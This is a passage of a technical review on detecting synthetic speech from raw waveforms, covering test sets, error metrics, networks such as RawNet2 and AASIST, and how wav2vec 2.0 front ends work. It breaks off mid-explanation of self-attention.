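# Detecting synthetic speech from the raw waveform: wav2vec 2.0, raw-signal networks and what their features capture

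## Spoofed speech, its detectors and how they are tested

Synthetic speech detection is the task of deciding whether the voice in a recording comes from a human speaker or a machine. Researchers call human recordings bona fide, genuine or real speech. Spoofed speech, which the press usually calls fake or deepfake speech, is speech that a machine has produced or altered to pass as a person's. A cloned voice can defeat automatic speaker verification, the software that call centres, phones and smart speakers use to check a speaker's identity from the voice alone. Spoofed speech can also deceive people. In 2019, fraudsters used AI software to imitate a chief executive and demand a transfer of $243,000 (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Audio Deepfake Detection*).

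A spoofing detector, also called a countermeasure, takes a recording and returns a score for how likely it is to be bona fide. Most detectors have a front end, which turns the audio into features, and a back end, which turns the features into a decision. For years engineers designed the front end by hand, typically as some form of spectrogram. Two newer families of detectors start from the raw audio samples. Raw-signal networks learn their own filters from labelled real and fake speech. Other detectors adapt a self-supervised model such as wav2vec 2.0, which is pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled human speech.

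### How a machine produces a waveform

Text-to-speech turns written words into speech. Voice conversion changes the voice in a recording to another person's while keeping the words. A synthesiser is any system that does either.

One of the text-to-speech systems in *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) follows the usual sequence of stages. Software first converts the text into speech sounds and pitch accents, and a duration model predicts how long each sound lasts. A neural network called the acoustic model then predicts 60 numbers per frame for the shape of the spectrum, along with the pitch and whether the voice is sounding. Finally, a vocoder turns these predictions into a waveform. The vocoder here is WaveNet, a network that generates audio sample by sample. Another system in the same collection needs only a few seconds of the target's voice and passes a spectrogram to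 a different neural vocoder. Many voice-conversion systems also end in a vocoder, after replacing the source speaker's spectral features with the target's.

Some synthesisers have no vocoder of this kind. The oldest approach cuts real recordings into short units and joins them, so most of the output is human speech, and a detector mainly has to find the joins. Some voice conversion systems filter the source speaker's waveform, so much of the original signal remains in the output.

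An artefact is a trace that the generating process leaves in the signal, and each stage can leave different ones. Yi and colleagues note that models that predict pitch from text tend to produce unnatural pitch movements, whereas voice conversion usually avoids this by copying a real person's pitch. Acoustic models average over many examples, which can smooth the spectrum too much. Many vocoders use a simplified model of phase (explained below). These faults are not always audible. In the listening tests that accompanied the 2019 collection, people could not tell some of the fakes from real speech.

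Newer designs have changed the chain. A neural codec is a network that compresses audio into a short sequence of discrete codes and decodes them back into sound. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes Maya1, which uses a language model with 3 billion parameters to predict such codes much as a chatbot predicts words. For each frame it chooses seven codes: one for rhythm (about 12 codes a second), two for articulation (23 a second) and four for fine spectral detail (47 a second). The codec's decoder then turns the codes into sound. Since a finite set of codes cannot represent every sound exactly, the rounding may leave a trace. MeloTTS, another recent system, merges the acoustic model and vocoder into one network, and Singh and colleagues expect it to leave periodic patterns at high frequencies and overly regular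 phase. They work for UncovAI, which sells a detector, and they did not measure these traces, so their descriptions are best read as hypotheses based on the architectures.

### Samples, magnitude and phase

A digital recording is a list of numbers. At 16 kHz, the usual sampling rate in this field, one second of audio is 16,000 numbers, one every 62.5 microseconds, and a four-second clip is 64,000. Such a list can represent frequencies only up to 8 kHz, half the sampling rate.

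To make a spectrogram, software slides a short window along this list, typically 25 milliseconds (400 samples) long and moving 10 milliseconds at a time. The short-time Fourier transform expresses each windowed stretch as a sum of pure tones. Each tone has a magnitude, meaning its strength, and a phase, meaning the position within its cycle. For window *t* and frequency *ω* the transform gives

X(t, ω) = |X(t, ω)| · e^(jφ(t, ω))

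where |X| is the magnitude and φ the phase. A spectrogram keeps |X|, or its square, and discards φ. Most versions also take a logarithm, and the popular mel spectrogram merges neighbouring frequencies into bands that grow wider towards the top of the range.

A click shows what is lost when only magnitudes are kept. If a 25-millisecond window is silent except for one non-zero sample, its magnitudes are the same wherever the click falls, leaving aside the tapering that analysis windows usually apply. Only the phase differs. Overlap between windows recovers part of the timing, because the click appears in some windows and not in others. The Griffin-Lim algorithm, which one of the 2019 synthesisers uses in place of a neural vocoder, uses this redundancy to estimate a plausible phase from magnitudes alone.

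The argument for working on the waveform is that nothing is discarded before learning begins. If a vocoder handles phase badly or leaves a glitch a few samples long, the evidence is still in the input, and the model can learn from the training data which aspects of it matter. Yi and colleagues add that hand-designed features carry their designers' biases.

Raw-waveform models may not owe their advantage to the extra information in their input. Hand-designed features can also capture phase, and researchers have built several from its rate of change across frequency or time, since the raw phase values show no stable pattern. Waveforms lose information too when they are resampled to 16 kHz, which removes everything above 8 kHz before any network receives them. The audio files in one collection from social media have an average sampling rate of 44.66 kHz. More importantly, a waveform gives a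 network access to phase and fine timing, but the network's first layers may average both away. In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) found that raw-waveform models outperformed spectrogram models. They wrote that the advantage "is assumed" to come from finer resolution, but their comparison did not test that assumption.

### Scores, error rates and rare fakes

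A detector gives each recording a score and accepts it as real if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. A higher threshold lets fewer fakes through but rejects more real recordings. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of real recordings rejected equals the share of fakes accepted.

Suppose a detector gives five real recordings the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five fakes the scores 0.65, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 wrongly rejects the real recording at 0.3 and wrongly accepts the fake at 0.65. Both error rates are one in five, so the EER is 20%. A threshold of 0.68 would reject every fake, but also two of the five real recordings. An EER of 0% means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and 50% is no better than chance.

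The measure is convenient because it does not depend on how many fakes the test contains. That is also its weakness as a guide to practice. Imagine a bank that receives 100,000 calls, of which one in 1,000 is fake, and a detector with a 2% EER running at the matching threshold. It catches 98 of the 100 fakes. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 real callers, which is 1,998 people. The bank gets about 20 false alarms for each fake it catches, and a flagged call has less than a 5% chance of being fake. To bring this down to one false alarm per fake caught, the detector would have to flag only about one real caller in 1,000, and at that stricter setting it would miss more fakes. (A warning for anyone who turns to the literature: there "false alarm" usually means a fake accepted as real, the opposite of its meaning here.)

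The most recent ASVspoof challenge built this concern into its main metric (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*). The metric assumes that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a real speaker. It therefore equals 1.9 times the share of real speech rejected plus the share of fakes accepted. At a 5% rate of fakes, the bank's detector would raise about 0.4 false alarms per fake caught, so this ratio depends heavily on the assumed rate.

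Even the headline version of this cost uses the best threshold for the test, which the organisers can find only because they have the correct labels. The same objection applies to the EER. In *MLAAD*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2024) instead report accuracy at a fixed threshold, arguing that practitioners without labelled data cannot know the optimal one. The ASVspoof 5 organisers also compute the cost at a threshold fixed in advance, which penalises a detector whose scores rank recordings well but are on the wrong scale.

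### The test sets

Much of the field has developed around ASVspoof, a series of public challenges whose organisers release training data and then score entries on recordings with hidden labels. The 2019 edition's logical access (LA) task covers text-to-speech and voice conversion fed directly into a system, not recordings replayed through a loudspeaker. Its real speech comes from VCTK, a corpus of English speakers recorded in a near-echo-free chamber. Six synthesisers produced the training fakes and 13 produced the evaluation fakes. Of those 13, 11 are new and two reuse algorithms from the training set with different voice data. Fakes outnumber real recordings by almost nine to one in the evaluation set, whereas most speech on any plausible phone line would be real.

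*ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes two of that year's challenge tasks. For LA, the organisers reused the 13 evaluation synthesisers from 2019 and sent both real and fake speech over actual telephone and internet-call connections, some running from France to Singapore. The deepfake task (DF) instead passes audio through the mp3, m4a and ogg compression that websites use, and it draws on three source collections and more than 100 synthesis algorithms. Entrants received no new training data and had to build their detectors from the clean 2019 recordings.

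ASVspoof 5 uses recordings that thousands of speakers made on their own varied devices, instead of studio recordings. Its contributors tuned their synthesisers against stand-in detectors, so the fakes were partly selected for their ability to fool detectors. Of the 16 evaluation attacks, seven add adversarial filters, which alter the audio to mislead a detector or a speaker-verification system. Several others are development-set synthesisers with a changed vocoder or added noise, so fewer than 16 are wholly new. The organisers passed some of the real speech and some of the fakes through Encodec, a neural codec. A detector that classifies all speech with codec traces as fake will therefore reject some real speech. The organisers also trimmed silence from the ends of the evaluation clips, because its length can serve as a shortcut, a cue that separates real from fake speech in one dataset but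 has nothing to do with synthesis.

The remaining sets come from outside the challenge series. For In-the-Wild, Müller, Czempin and colleagues cut up 219 video and audio files openly labelled as deepfakes of public figures, then looked for genuine clips of the same people with similar background noise and emotion. MLAAD is a growing library of text-to-speech output, which covered 21 models in January 2024 and 205 in September 2026. It contains only fakes, so the matching real speech comes from a separate corpus. That corpus covers eight languages and MLAAD covers 54, so if the two are paired carelessly, a detector could learn to tell real from fake by language.

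*Deepfake-Eval-2024* is probably the test set closest to what fact-checkers encounter. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered media that users of social networks and of the checking service TrueMedia.org had flagged as suspicious, so the dataset is harder than a random sample of online audio. Where the team could not trace a recording to its source, they marked it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake. The labels are therefore somewhat biased towards fakes that existing detectors already catch, as the team acknowledge.

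| Test set | Year | Synthesisers | Recording conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 LA | 2019 | 6 in training; 13 in evaluation, 11 of them new | Studio English, no transmission |
| ASVspoof 2021 LA | 2021 | The same 13 | Studio English over phone and internet calls; 7 conditions |
| ASVspoof 2021 DF | 2021 | Over 100 | Three source collections; 9 compression conditions |
| In-the-Wild | 2022 | Unknown | Online clips of 58 English-speaking public figures |
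| ASVspoof 5 | 2024 | 32 attacks: 8 training, 8 development, 16 evaluation | English on varied devices; 11 codec conditions plus uncompressed |
| MLAAD (version 11) | 2024, updated 2026 | 205 text-to-speech models | Fakes only, 54 languages |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Collected 2024 | Unknown | Social media audio, 42 languages |

### Three kinds of novelty

Whether a detector "generalises" can depend on how the test recordings differ from its training data, and they can differ in at least three ways. A recording may come from an unseen synthesiser, one whose output was not in the training data. It may come from a new recording domain, with other speakers, microphones, rooms, languages or styles of talking. Or it may have passed through a new transmission channel, such as a phone network or a social media site's compression. A change of domain or channel affects real speech too, so it can cause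 more false alarms even if the fakes are no better.

The test sets differ widely in how well they isolate these changes. ASVspoof 2019 LA changes the synthesiser and the speakers but keeps the same corpus and studio, so Müller, Czempin and colleagues argue that it cannot measure generalisation on its own. ASVspoof 2021 LA keeps the 2019 evaluation synthesisers and speakers and varies the channel, so comparing its seven conditions isolates the channel's effect fairly well. The DF task changes all three, although its labels let researchers separate the effects of source collection and compression. In-the-Wild and Deepfake-Eval-2024 also change everything at once, and because nobody knows which synthesisers made their fakes, researchers cannot tell what causes a high error rate on them.

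Moving to another dataset does not guarantee a new domain either. Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets*, traced the real speech in 39 datasets and found that many draw on the same few corpora, including VCTK. A detector trained on one dataset and tested on another may therefore score well because it recognises a familiar studio. The published documentation the researchers used rarely lists the exact speakers, so they could not measure how much the datasets overlap. The choice of training corpus also matters a great deal. Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Corpus Training in SSL-Based Anti-Spoofing Models*, found that one detector's EER on ASVspoof 5 rose from 4.64% to 12.68% when they trained it on the 2019 data instead of ASVspoof 5's own. That swap changes both the synthesisers and the recording domain.

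## Networks trained from scratch on the waveform

A raw-signal network trained from scratch learns only from labelled recordings, which are scarce. Most of these networks use the training part of ASVspoof 2019 LA, which has 25,380 recordings. Only 2,580 are real, and the fakes come from six synthesisers. Designers therefore have to decide how much of the network to fix in advance. The earliest designs learned almost everything. Many later ones have a simpler first layer and far fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the most accurate have dropped the recurrent layers that earlier designs used to track speech over time.

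### The CLDNN: convolution, memory, classifier

The CLDNN is named after its convolutional, long short-term memory (LSTM) and fully connected layers. In *End-to-End Spoofing Detection with Raw Waveform CLDNNs* (2020, first published in 2017), Dinkel, Chen and colleagues trained one on raw audio to detect spoofing.

The network cuts a recording into pieces of 560 samples, or 35 milliseconds. Its first layer, the time convolution, has 39 filters, each with 400 learned weights covering 25 milliseconds. As a filter slides along the piece, the layer multiplies the weights by the samples beneath them and adds up the products, so the sum is large where the waveform resembles the filter. Pooling then keeps the largest response from each filter, which reduces 560 samples to 39 numbers, about as many as a standard set of hand-designed features. A second convolution runs across these 39 numbers and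 detects patterns among neighbouring filters.

Two LSTM layers then process the pieces in order. An LSTM updates a memory at each step, using learned rules for what to add and what to drop. The memory state after the last piece goes through a fully connected layer to four outputs, one each for genuine, synthesised, converted and replayed speech. The detector's score is the log probability of "genuine".

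The pooling step limits how such a network can use fine timing. The later layers receive the strength of each filter's best match within a 35-millisecond piece, but not the sample where it occurred. A short glitch can affect the decision only if one of the 400-weight filters responds to it.

Dinkel and colleagues tested the network on data from the BTAS 2016 competition, which consist mainly of replay attacks, in which someone plays a recording to the system. They measured the half total error rate, the average of the share of fakes accepted and the share of real recordings rejected, at a threshold chosen on separate development data. The smaller of two versions of the CLDNN had an error rate of 0.82%, against 1.26% for the previous best system. The larger version, with about twice as many units in most layers, had 1.56%. A combination of networks that the same team trained on hand-designed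 features reached 1.21%. Changing the size of the CLDNN therefore made a bigger difference than changing the input, so the result is weak evidence that the waveform itself is a better input.

An LSTM usually benefits from longer sequences, but when the researchers trained the larger version on longer sequences, its error rate rose from 1.56% with 25 pieces to 1.70% with 50 and 2.18% with 70. They suggest that the convolutions may account for most of the model's performance, or that longer sequences may leave too few separate training examples. They did not train a version without the LSTM, which might have shown which explanation was right.

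They also deliberately left silences in the recordings, because synthesisers tend to produce unusually long ones. That was sensible for a competition, but it encourages the kind of shortcut that the ASVspoof 5 organisers later tried to remove by trimming their clips.

### Sinc filters

The CLDNN's first layer has 39 × 400 = 15,600 weights to learn. In *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, Ravanelli and Bengio (2018) observed that when training data are scarce, filters learned without constraints are often noisy or respond to several unrelated frequency bands. Their network, SincNet, restricts each filter to be a band-pass filter, which lets through frequencies between a lower limit f₁ and an upper limit f₂ and blocks the rest.

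Such a filter is the difference between two low-pass filters, one that passes everything below f₂ and one that passes everything below f₁. Written as a list of weights, it is

g[n] = 2f₂ · sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ · sinc(2πf₁n), with sinc(x) = sin(x)/x

where n counts samples from the middle of the filter, and f₁ and f₂ are in cycles per sample (at 16 kHz, 1,000 Hz is 0.0625). A perfect band-pass filter would be infinitely long. SincNet cuts it to a fixed length and multiplies it by a Hamming window, a curve that tapers the ends and so reduces the ripples that cutting causes.

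Training adjusts only f₁ and f₂ for each filter, so a SincNet layer of 80 filters has 160 parameters. A standard layer with 100 weights per filter would have 8,000. In speaker identification, the constraint helped most on the smaller of two datasets, where SincNet misidentified 0.85% of test sentences, compared with 1.65% for the same network with unconstrained filters. On the larger dataset, the error rates were 0.96% and 1.00%.

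The filters are also symmetric about their middle, so they delay all frequencies equally and do not distort phase. Each output of a sinc layer is still a waveform, confined to one band, whereas a magnitude spectrogram discards phase. This difference matters for an argument about phase later made for RawNet2.

### RawNet2 and the loss of time resolution

RawNet2 began as a speaker verification network. In *Improved RawNet with Feature Map Scaling for Text-independent Speaker Verification*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2020) reported that it had half the error of an earlier raw-waveform network. Tak, Patino and colleagues (2020) then adapted it to spoofing detection in *End-to-End Anti-Spoofing with RawNet2*.

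The first layer has 128 sinc filters. Tak and colleagues fixed the filters' frequency bands because networks that learned them overfitted, matching the few training synthesisers too closely to recognise others. They also shortened the filters from 251 samples to 129, about 8 milliseconds, because this worked better. A shorter filter locates an event more precisely in time but separates frequencies less sharply. As a rule of thumb, an 8-millisecond filter cannot resolve differences much below 125 Hz.

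RawNet2 then applies six residual blocks. A residual block adds its input back to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. Each block has two convolutions that combine three neighbouring steps at a time, followed by pooling that keeps the largest of every three successive values.

The block then applies feature map scaling. It averages each filter's output c over the clip, and a small layer turns the averages into a weight r between 0 and 1 for each filter. Each filter's output becomes c · r + r, which strengthens the filters that are informative for that clip.

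Finally, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, processes the remaining time steps in order and condenses them into 1,024 numbers. Fully connected layers then compute the decision from these numbers.

The network takes 64,000 samples, about four seconds of audio, repeating short recordings and cropping long ones. It pools by three seven times, once in the first layer and once in each residual block, which limits the timing detail that reaches the GRU.

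| Point in RawNet2 | Steps left | Samples per step | Time between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 64,000 | 1 | 0.06 ms |
| After the sinc layer and its pooling | 21,290 | 3 | 0.19 ms |
| After two residual blocks | 2,365 | 27 | 1.7 ms |
| After four residual blocks | 262 | 243 | 15 ms |
| After six residual blocks | 29 | 2,187 | 137 ms |

The GRU therefore receives 29 steps, about 137 milliseconds apart (3⁷ = 2,187 samples), whereas the frames of an ordinary spectrogram are 10 milliseconds apart. Tracing the filter widths back through the layers shows that each step draws on about 6,700 samples, or 0.42 seconds of audio. A fault that lasts a few samples can reach the GRU only if the sinc filters or the first few convolutions respond to it and the response survives the pooling. Any sensitivity to fine timing has to come from those early layers, because the GRU receives only the slower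 pattern of their responses.

### The A17 result

On the ASVspoof 2019 LA evaluation set, RawNet2 was worse overall than a much simpler baseline, a statistical classifier on hand-designed spectral features with fine frequency resolution. The lowest EER of any RawNet2 version was 4.66%, compared with 3.50% for the baseline.

RawNet2 did better than the baseline on one attack, A17. This voice conversion system modifies the source speaker's waveform directly instead of generating a new one, and it had defeated most detectors in the 2019 challenge. Tak and colleagues report the tandem detection cost function (t-DCF), which measures how much spoofing and the detector's own errors harm the speaker verification system behind it, so lower is better. RawNet2 with evenly spaced filters had a t-DCF of 0.181 on A17, about half the baseline's 0.352.

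The two kinds of detector also made different mistakes, so combining their scores helped. The baseline and one RawNet2 version together had an EER of 1.12%, far below that of either alone. Adding the other two versions left the EER almost unchanged, at 1.14%, and reduced the cost on A17 to 0.081.

Tak and colleagues offer a hypothesis to explain this. A17 recordings contain occasional clicks. The researchers suspect that these artefacts are related to phase, that the sinc filters preserve them because the filters do not distort phase, and that RawNet2 then picks them out through "temporal attention", which lets it focus on particular moments. They did not test any of this. A test would have to change only the phase of the recordings.

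The same paper contains reasons for doubt. The researchers had found that detectors using hand-designed features can catch A17 if A17 recordings are in the training data. Those features must therefore contain the traces, and the difficulty is learning to recognise them from other synthesisers' fakes. RawNet2 may have generalised better from the six training synthesisers to this one attack, without using any information that the baseline lacked. The idea of temporal attention also fits the architecture poorly. Feature map scaling applies the same weight to a filter throughout the clip, so only the pooling and the GRU can favour particular moments, and the GRU works in steps of 137 milliseconds.

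RawNet2 also performed poorly on hard attacks in general. *Raw Differentiable Architecture Search for Speech Deepfake and Spoofing Detection* (Ge, Patino and colleagues, 2021) lists the worst attack for each of about a dozen detectors. RawNet2's was A18, another voice conversion system, on which it had an EER of 16.30%.

### How much the recurrent layer contributes

In networks like RawNet2, the GRU has by far the most parameters. Ge and colleagues built a related network, Raw PC-DARTS, in which a search algorithm chooses the operations in the convolutional layers. Of its 24.5 million parameters, 77% are in the GRU and 18% are in the convolutional layers that the search was meant to improve. Its EER was 1.77%. In the same comparison, Res-TSSDNet, a waveform network with no recurrent layer and only 0.35 million parameters, had an EER of 1.64%.

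*RW-Resnet* (Ma, Ren and Xu, 2021) also has no recurrent layers. It applies convolutions along the waveform, treats the resulting channels as a frequency axis, and passes this learned two-dimensional representation to a standard image-recognition network. Its EER was 2.98%, lower than RawNet2's. These networks show that a good detector does not need a GRU, but they differ from RawNet2 in too many ways to show what the GRU contributed to it.

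In a more controlled study, *TO-Rawnet*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2023) kept RawNet2's GRU but replaced the ordinary convolutions in front of it with dilated ones. A dilated convolution leaves gaps between the steps it combines, so the same few weights span a longer stretch of audio. Here the gaps double from block to block, up to 32 steps. This change alone reduced the EER from 4.66% to 2.86%. Used alone, a training penalty that discourages correlation between the first-layer filters reduced it to 3.19%. The two together reduced it to 1.58%.

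These are averages over three runs. They probably overstate the method's performance a little, because the team compared three network sizes on the evaluation set and reported the best one. But with both changes, the other two sizes had 1.97% and 2.56%, still far below 4.66%. Since wider context in the convolutions helped so much, the GRU had probably not been supplying enough of it. This would also fit the CLDNN's odd results with longer sequences.

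Designers still use recurrent layers. In *End-to-end Audio Deepfake Detection from RAW Waveforms*, Di Pierno, Guarnera and colleagues (2025) describe RawNetLite, a small network with three residual blocks and a bidirectional GRU. They credit the GRU with capturing long-range patterns of speaker and rhythm. But none of the studies from the CLDNN to RawNetLite compares the same network with and without its recurrent layer, so the layer's contribution can only be inferred.

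### Graph attention over time and frequency

RawGAT-ST, which Tak, Jung and colleagues (2021) introduced in *End-to-End Spectro-Temporal Graph Attention Networks for Speaker Verification Anti-Spoofing*, replaces the GRU with graph attention, which does not inherently account for the order of its inputs. The network passes the waveform through 70 fixed sinc filters, treats their outputs as an image with the filters as the frequency axis, and applies two-dimensional convolutions. Pooling then produces a grid of 23 frequency bands by 29 time segments, with 64 numbers in each cell. During training, the network also blanks out a random run of up to 14 neighbouring filters so that it cannot rely on a single band.

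The network makes two summaries of this grid. For each frequency band it takes the largest absolute value over all time segments, which gives 23 nodes. For each time segment it takes the largest over all bands, which gives 29 nodes. Each node is a list of 64 numbers, h. Within each set, every node exchanges information with every other through graph attention. The weight that node n gives to node u is

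α(u, n) = exp(W · (hₙ ⊙ hᵤ)) / Σᵥ exp(W · (hₙ ⊙ hᵥ))

where ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element, W is a learned list of weights and the sum runs over all nodes v. The weights for each node add up to one. The new value of node n is the weighted sum of all the nodes, transformed by a further layer and added to a transformed copy of the old value.

A pooling step then scores the nodes and discards the least informative ones, leaving 14 frequency nodes and 23 time nodes. The network converts each set to 12 nodes, multiplies the two sets together, and applies attention once more before classifying the speech as real or synthetic.

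The time segments are as coarse as in RawNet2, 29 for about four seconds, and the attention formula does not use their order. The EER still fell to 1.06%, against 5.54% for the RawNet2 version used as the baseline. The t-DCF fell from 0.629 to 0.080 on A18 and from 0.240 to 0.055 on A17. These results suggest that the order of events at this scale is not an important cue.

Tak and colleagues removed parts of the network to see which mattered. The EER rose to 2.47% without the pooling of nodes, to 1.87% without the frequency branch, and to only 1.13% without the time branch. This suggests that the network relies more on which frequency bands contain faults than on when the faults occur, although each band's value still depends on faults that may have been brief.

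Jung, Heo and colleagues (2021), in *AASIST*, retrained RawGAT-ST several times, changing only the random seed (the number that sets the network's starting weights), and found that its EER varied between 1.19% and 2.06%. A gap of 0.07 points between single runs, like the one above, is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

AASIST, their own network, keeps the same encoder but changes how the two graphs are joined. Multiplying them together is crude because frequency nodes and time nodes describe different things. AASIST instead connects every node in one set to every node in the other and uses three separate weight vectors for attention: one between frequency nodes, one between time nodes and one across the two. An extra "stack node" receives information from all the others but sends none back. Two copies of these graph layers run in parallel, and the network takes the element-wise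 maximum of their outputs, so each copy can specialise in different artefacts. The final layer receives the maximum and the average of the nodes, along with the stack node.

AASIST averaged an EER of 1.13% over three runs, with a best of 0.83%. The retrained RawGAT-ST averaged 1.39%. AASIST's average rose to 1.44% without the three-way attention, 1.35% without the parallel copies, and 1.21% without the stack node. The increase from removing the stack node is well within the range that different random seeds can produce. An 85,000-parameter version of AASIST reached 0.99% in its best run.

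| Network | How it handles time after the first layer | Parameters | EER, ASVspoof 2019 LA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | Convolutions, then GRU | 25.4 million | 4.66% |
| RW-Resnet | Convolutions | Not reported | 2.98% |
| Raw PC-DARTS | Searched convolutions, then GRU | 24.5 million | 1.77% |
| Res-TSSDNet | Dilated convolutions | 0.35 million | 1.64% |
| TO-Rawnet | Dilated convolutions, then GRU | Not reported | 1.58% (average) |
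| RawGAT-ST | Convolutions, then graph attention | 0.44 million | 1.06%; 1.39% (average) when retrained |
| AASIST | Convolutions, then joint graph attention | 0.30 million | 1.13% (average); 0.83% (best) |

Jung and colleagues point out that five of the six best single systems on this test took raw waveforms as input. The sixth used a Fourier spectrum and had an EER of 1.14%, practically the same as AASIST's average. The choice of input therefore matters less among the top systems than the ranking suggests.

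Ge and colleagues instead argue for the waveform by comparing each system's error rate on its worst attack. Most of the waveform networks in their comparison had comparatively low rates, including 4.96% for Raw PC-DARTS and 6.01% for Res-TSSDNet, while most systems using hand-designed features had rates between 6% and 30%. This is a better argument than the pooled EER, because an attacker can choose the attack that works. But the lowest worst-attack error rate, 3.76%, belongs to a network that uses hand-designed features, and RawNet2's 16.30% is among the higher ones. Using the waveform may make it easier to build a detector without a glaring weakness, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing so.

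### Changing the first layer

The evidence is mixed on whether raw-signal networks benefit from fitting their filters to the task. Ge and colleagues tried three ways of spacing the sinc filters, each with fixed and with learned bands. With mel spacing, which puts more filters at low frequencies, fixed filters gave an EER of 1.77% and learned ones 3.62%. Learning helped with the other two spacings, lowering the EER from 3.29% to 2.10% with even spacing and from 3.25% to 2.80% with inverse-mel spacing. An unconstrained first layer with no sinc shape had an EER of 2.49%, better than four of the six sinc settings. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller gaps may be chance.

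The starting point matters partly because learned filters may not move far from it. Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, trained adjustable filters to detect speech and to identify bird species, and found that the filters stayed close to their initial values even though performance improved overall. They did not study spoofing, but similar behaviour there would explain why the three spacings gave such different results even when the bands were free to change.

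The main alternative to the sinc filter is the Gabor filter, a pure tone under a bell-shaped envelope, with an adjustable centre frequency and width. Yi and colleagues note that, unlike a sinc filter, it needs no separate window and gives the best possible compromise between precision in time and in frequency.

Maciejko (2026), in *Audio Spoof Detection with GaborNet*, put Gabor filters into both RawNet2 and RawGAT-ST. The filters produce complex numbers, so the layer takes their squared magnitude. This keeps the energy in each band over time but discards the phase within the band, so the later layers receive something like a very finely sampled spectrogram. Maciejko also tried LEAF, a complete front end that adds smoothing and a form of automatic volume control to each band.

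| First layer | RawNet2, all attacks | RawNet2, A17 | RawNet2, A18 | RawGAT-ST, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinc | 4.131% | 6.244% | 9.242% | 1.778% |
| Gabor | 4.025% | 3.579% | 17.52% | 2.000% |
| LEAF | 3.807% | 2.299% | 10.01% | 2.406% |

The new layers slightly improved RawNet2 and slightly worsened RawGAT-ST. On A17, RawNet2's error fell by almost half with Gabor filters and by more than half with LEAF. This counts against the idea that RawNet2 detects A17 through the phase that sinc filters preserve, because the new layers discard that phase and should then have raised the error. The result is compatible with the clicks in Tak and colleagues' hypothesis, since a click would still show up as a burst of energy in many bands.

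This is weak evidence, however, because the networks differed in more than the type of filter. Maciejko gives 20 filters for the sinc version of RawNet2 and 32 for that of RawGAT-ST, but 70 for the Gabor versions. He reports one figure per network, and the differences over all attacks are smaller than those that Jung and colleagues obtained by changing the seed. He also attributes the 1.778% to RawGAT-ST with sinc filters in one table and to the Gabor version in another. In his results, the LEAF version of RawGAT-ST depended on time far more than the original did. Its EER was 6.787% with only the frequency branch and 1.996% with only the time branch, the reverse of the pattern that Tak and colleagues found.

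Parts of these networks are still used, including in systems that are not trained entirely from scratch. RawNet2 still serves as a baseline. Ahmed, Janeja and Purushotham (2026), in *Multi-Speaker Conversational Audio Deepfake*, trained it on two-speaker conversations and measured 90% accuracy. Sinc filters now also appear alongside pre-trained models, for example in *Domain-Adaptive Dual-Gating Mixture of Experts for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026). *SpAArSIST* (2026) describes AASIST as a back end, whose graph layers receive features from a self-supervised model instead of from the sinc filters and residual blocks that Jung and colleagues trained.

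## How wav2vec 2.0 turns a waveform into features

Raw-signal networks have to learn about speech in general and about fakes in particular from the same 25,380 labelled recordings. The wav2vec 2.0 approach separates general learning about speech from training for a specific task. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, trained a network on up to 53,200 hours of unlabelled speech, then adapted it to speech recognition. With ten minutes of transcribed speech and a language model, they got a word error rate of 4.8% on clean audiobook recordings. Researchers in spoofing detection, who also have little labelled data, adopted the model.

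### From 64,600 samples to 201 frames

Take a clip of 64,600 samples, about four seconds at 16 kHz. The software rescales it to zero mean and unit variance, which removes differences in overall loudness. Seven convolutional layers with 512 filters each then process it in turn. A layer whose filters are k steps wide and move s steps at a time (the stride) turns n steps into

⌊(n − k)/s⌋ + 1

steps, where the brackets mean rounding down. The first layer has k = 10 and s = 5, so it produces 64,590/5 + 1 = 12,919 steps.

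| Layer | Filter width | Stride | Steps left | Samples between steps | Samples behind each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 12,919 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 6,459 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3,229 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1,614 | 40 | 80 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 806 | 80 | 160 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 403 | 160 | 240 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 201 | 320 | 400 |

The spacing between a layer's output steps is the product of the strides up to and including that layer. Each layer lengthens the stretch of audio behind a step by (k − 1) times the previous layer's spacing, where k is the kernel width. The last layer therefore adds 1 × 160 samples to the previous 240, for a total of 400. The clip becomes 201 frames, one every 20 milliseconds, and each frame is a list of 512 numbers computed from 25 milliseconds of audio.

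wav2vec 2.0 produces one frame every 20 milliseconds. That is half the frame rate of an ordinary spectrogram with the same 25-millisecond window, but the steps are almost seven times shorter than the 137-millisecond steps that reach RawNet2's recurrent layer. Depending on what the filters learn, a frame may also preserve timing within its window, such as the position of a click. Each frame has 512 numbers to describe 400 samples, and the layers shorten the sequence with strided convolutions, whereas RawNet2's pooling keeps only the largest of every three values.

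### Context from the whole clip

A linear layer converts each frame to 1,024 numbers in the large version (768 in the base version). Another convolution, 128 frames or about 2.6 seconds wide, adds information about the frames' relative positions. The frames then pass through 24 Transformer blocks (12 in the base version).

The core of a Transformer block is self-attention, a close relative of the graph attention in AASIST. From each frame i the block computes three lists of numbers, a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The weight that frame i gives to frame j is

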